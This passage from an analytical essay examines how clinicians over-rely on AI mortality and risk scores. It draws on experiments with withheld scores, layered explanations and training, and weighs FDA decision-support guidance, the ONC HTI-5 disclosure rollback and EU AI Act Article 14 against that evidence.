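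The researchers used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold. They hid every wrong score and also some correct ones, which made up about 11% of the hidden scores, because a real system would make some mistakes. The table covers only the conditions whose score was chosen for withholding, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses.

| | No model | Wrong scores shown | Scores withheld |
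|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% (47–75) | 50% (36–65) | 55% (40–69) |
| Needed treatments not given (false negatives) | 31% (22–42) | 41% (31–53) | 42% (31–53) |
| Unneeded treatments given (false positives) | 40% (18–67) | 55% (28–79) | 41% (19–68) |

Wrong scores lowered clinicians' accuracy by 12 percentage points, and withholding those scores recovered 5 of those points. The remaining 7-point gap could be due to chance. However, clinicians failed to give 42% of needed treatments when the model withheld its score, compared with 31% when they had no model, and this increase was statistically significant.

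Whether withholding the wrong scores counts as a success depends on the alternative. Compared with showing them, it prevented 14 unneeded treatments for every 100 patients who didn't need one, and resulted in about one more missed treatment per 100. Compared with having no model, it prevented no unneeded treatments and resulted in 11 more missed treatments per 100. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be the more dangerous error in respiratory failure.

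They suggest two reasons for the missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken a withheld score to mean the condition was absent, even though each had to confirm beforehand that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Or the conditions that still had scores may have come to mind more easily. Case order could also have contributed, because the cases without a model always came first and clinicians may have been less careful by the end. Clinicians rated cases as slightly harder when the model withheld scores (1.27 on a four-point scale, compared with 1.17 with no model).

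Clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool at work seemed to be affected most when scores were withheld. Their false negative rate was 13 percentage points above baseline, compared with 2 points for those who had used one. Withholding scores helped nurse practitioners and physician assistants recover 13 of the 18 points of accuracy they lost to wrong scores, while physicians recovered only 2 of 10. The researchers did not test these differences for statistical significance. The experienced users were also more often older, male and physicians, so experience with such tools may not be the cause.

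A real system would choose which scores to hide less accurately because it couldn't check them against the correct diagnosis. It would show some wrong scores and hide more of the correct ones. With a mortality score, nobody can be certain that a single estimate is wrong, so the system would have to withhold scores for other reasons, such as missing blood tests or a patient unlike those in the training data.

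The result may also apply only partly to dashboards. Jabbour and colleagues mention a 2022 experiment on wildlife conservation in which the AI either showed or hid its whole answer, and hiding it reduced the harm from wrong advice. A dashboard with a single mortality score resembles that experiment. One with several scores, such as CoMET's separate estimates for the heart and the lungs, is closer to the clinical experiment, since a nurse who sees a high breathing score and a blank for circulation might look only at the lungs. A blank space is risky on either kind of dashboard. A message such as "No score: this patient has cancer, and the model has not been tested in such patients. Assess as usual" would at least give the doctor a reason for the missing score.

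### Revealing detail in layers

A layered display starts with a short summary and puts the details a click or two away. It is meant to let a busy clinician check the score without reading 40 laboratory values. AICare works this way, and so does CONCERN, whose colored icon opens a screen of reasons. Zhu and colleagues also describe an interface by Panigutti and coworkers that presents a summary in words before the raw data to prevent information overload.

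Layering the details is reasonable because explanations that add reading without helping clinicians find errors waste their time. But the layers protect only clinicians who open them, and AICare's senior clinicians explored the risk curve more than the juniors, who arguably had more need to. There is no good evidence that layering reduces over-reliance, since the AICare study had no version with all the details on one page for comparison.

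What a dashboard shows first matters more than how many layers it has. For example, a warning that a patient's albumin result is three weeks old should appear beside the score, because a doctor who doesn't know about the problem has no reason to click. The full list of features can go in a lower layer. A hospital can easily log which layers clinicians open and for which patients, and should do so before it counts a lower layer as a safeguard.

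### Showing where the model fails

Clinicians could also learn which patients a model is unreliable for. For example, AICare's developers excluded dialysis patients with cancer, so a doctor should know not to rely on the score for them. But general descriptions may do little. Kostopoulou and colleagues gave such descriptions to general practitioners and found no discernible difference in the doctors' decisions.

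A warning tied to the patient on the screen might work better, because the doctor wouldn't have to remember a list of exceptions. Showing the model's past results might also work better. For example, the dashboard could show "Of the last 200 patients here with scores of 40% to 50%, 44 died." That is 22%, so a doctor can see that the model overestimates risk in this range, which no list of features would reveal. But treatment prompted by the score may have prevented some deaths, and a small hospital might need years to collect data on 200 such patients. No published experiment seems to have tested either kind of display on a mortality score.

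### Training

Training could teach clinicians what a score means, when it fails and how easily people over-rely on it. A brief instruction was not enough in the selective prediction study, where participants missed treatments even though they had just confirmed that a withheld score gave no information about the patient. Jabbour and colleagues think that more thorough training might have prevented this.

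More evidence supports practice with a failing system, though it comes from outside medicine. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid. Those who had seen the aid make mistakes during training checked its advice more carefully afterwards. A hospital could similarly have doctors judge past cases, including some in which the score was badly wrong.

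Experience on the job is a poor substitute for training when a score predicts far ahead. A nurse learns within a day whether a deterioration warning was correct, but a kidney specialist waits a year for each outcome, and one patient's death or survival is little evidence of whether 40% was the right estimate. Training also takes staff time, and a hospital has to repeat it for new staff and whenever the model changes.

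### The FDA's test of independent review

In the United States, whether a dashboard explains its advice can determine how closely regulators look at it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as medical devices, but a 2016 law exempts decision-support software that meets four conditions. The software must not analyze medical images or signals such as heart tracings, must work from ordinary medical information, and must support a health professional's decision without directing it. It must also let the professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

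The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency revised twice in January, sets out how it interprets the law. The guidance is not binding. To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers:

- state the software's purpose, users and patients;
- list its inputs and the quality of data they require;
- describe in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm, including its results in different groups of patients;
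- show relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected data.

The FDA also recommends, in effect, layered displays that show the most useful information first and make further detail available. It doesn't require SHAP values or any other method. But in one of its examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the test partly because the doctor can't find out which "key variables" influenced the recommendation. A list of features would help provide that information.

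Software for urgent decisions can't meet the fourth condition, however well it explains itself, because the FDA considers the clinician unlikely to have time to review the basis. Several of its examples involve predicted risks:

| Prediction | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| Death within 90 days or one year after a lung transplant, for planning | Does not intend to enforce device rules |
| Death during surgery or the hospital stay, from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate escalation | Device |
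| Future cardiovascular events | Does not intend to enforce device rules |
| A cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours | Device |
| Alarm for a life-threatening condition such as sepsis | Device |

By analogy, a one-year mortality score based on occasional blood tests could probably avoid device regulation, while CoMET and the electrocardiogram alert could not, because they analyze signals. Cases in between are harder to classify. For example, a 31-day score predicts risk over weeks, but emergency doctors would use it within hours. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), from the law firm Covington, notes that the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

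### Disclosure rules that end in December

A separate American rule requires disclosure of facts about the model as a whole. It applies to electronic records software certified through a voluntary program run by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). HHS (2023), ONC's parent department, reported that certified software supported care at more than 96% of hospitals. Since January 2025, certified software that supplies a predictive tool has had to give users access to 31 facts about it, including who paid for it, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and its known risks, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). Developers also have to manage those risks. Alabama HIMSS's *Healthcare Reform* lists dashboards and alerts among the tools the rule can cover.

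The disclosure and risk-management requirements end on December 28, 2026. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that ONC first proposed dropping them along with 34 of its 60 certification criteria, citing a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. The final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), came out on October 28 and removes only 14 criteria, but it still drops both requirements, as Pennic (2026) confirms in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*.

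ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened these "model cards" during care, that compliance was a burden, and that algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and for federal nondiscrimination rules. The first reason is believable, and it suggests that other safeguards clinicians have to click to see may also go unopened. But most public comments opposed the change, and some commenters replied that the main readers were the hospital teams that choose and monitor software. Nonalgorithmic makes the same argument and advises hospitals to use their purchase contracts to require vendors to provide the 31 facts. Large hospitals can probably insist on this, but small ones may have to accept what the vendor offers.

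Nonalgorithmic adds that the nondiscrimination rule is now the only federal rule left for tools outside FDA review. That is slightly too strong for software that escapes review by meeting the four conditions, because its developer must still let clinicians see the basis of its advice. But the developer can judge for itself whether it has done so, and no federal reviewer has to check before a hospital uses the software.

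### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override it, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

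High-risk systems include AI that is part of a medical device, or is one itself, if the device needs approval from an outside body. Most software that estimates a patient's risk of death to guide treatment would probably qualify. Under the Act as adopted, Article 14 applies to such devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to as late as August 2, 2028. On either date, the article doesn't yet bind developers of these devices. (Emergency triage systems are on a separate list with an earlier date.)

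### How the rules compare with the experiments

The FDA's fourth condition works only if clinicians use the information they get, but the law requires only that the developer intend to make independent review possible. In the experiments, clinicians often didn't carry out that review. The intensive care doctors who set sepsis doses spent about four seconds longer on cases that came with an explanation, and heat maps did not reliably protect hospital clinicians from a model that had learned to predict age. In the blood-product experiment, explanations made doctors follow the advice more closely. A display can therefore meet the FDA's condition and still increase the reliance the condition is meant to limit.

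The evidence partly supports the FDA's view that automation bias increases when there is no time to consider other information. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists relied more on the model under time pressure, but they also cite conflicting results from other fields, where some studies found more reliance on automation and others found less.

Under the exemption, a developer of a one-year mortality score can avoid device regulation by explaining the score well enough, while urgent warnings remain regulated. Yet errors in a one-year score are especially hard for clinicians to notice, because outcomes arrive late and the listed reasons usually look sensible. Only the score's lower stakes and the time doctors have to think could justify regulating it more lightly. That justification is fair when doctors use the score to plan a conversation, but less reasonable when they use it to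 decide who gets a transplant.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act relies partly on users being aware that they may over-rely on a system. That may not be enough, since even people who say they are skeptical can follow wrong advice. The power to override a score is limited in the same way, because a doctor will use it only if she suspects an error.

The FDA already says some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their software meets the fourth condition. Regulators could address much of the over-reliance by asking for tests that include planted errors and a group that sees the score without the explanation. Developers would then have to show that clinicians reject wrong scores at least as often with the explanation as without it.

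### Why require explanations anyway?

An explanation that doesn't improve a doctor's decision may still help auditors find out later what went wrong. Researchers examining a pneumonia model outside patient care found that it treated asthma as protective. A hospital that stores the reasons for each score can look for similar patterns among hundreds of patients, or discover after one death that the model had used an old albumin result.

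Records of what people did with the advice are just as important. Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve payment for treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. Clinicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. The public knows this only because somebody kept the records and a campaign group obtained them through a lawsuit.

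Explanations also let people challenge a score on specific grounds. Suppose a hospital uses mortality scores to help allocate intensive care beds, and a patient's family learns that her score was too high for her to get one. Without an explanation, they can only say that they disagree. If the explanation shows that the score counted a cancer she never had, they can ask the hospital to correct the error and run the model again. This argument for explanations is strongest when a score helps ration care, and weaker when it only prompts an oncologist to talk with a patient.

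The argument from accountability is complicated because explanations can also make it easier to blame doctors for an AI's errors. Zhu and colleagues cite Hussain and coworkers, who warn that clinicians become "liability sinks" if they are responsible for these errors but cannot understand or prevent them. It does seem unfair to blame a doctor for following a score she could not check. But once the screen has listed the reasons for the score, a vendor can argue that she had everything she needed to spot the mistake, although the experiments suggest that most clinicians would have missed it. Under the FDA's exemption, a developer who explains more can also face less regulation and leave more of the responsibility with the doctor.

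These arguments justify a duty to keep explanations for hospitals, patients and investigators, but they don't justify treating a feature list on the screen as protection against over-reliance. An investigator needs more than the list, since SHAP values depend on choices such as the baseline, and attention weights may not reflect what drove the score. A more useful record would contain the exact inputs, the model version, the score, what the screen showed, and the doctor's own estimate if she gave one before seeing the score. An investigator could then correct the albumin value, rerun the model, and see how far off the score was and how far the doctor followed it.
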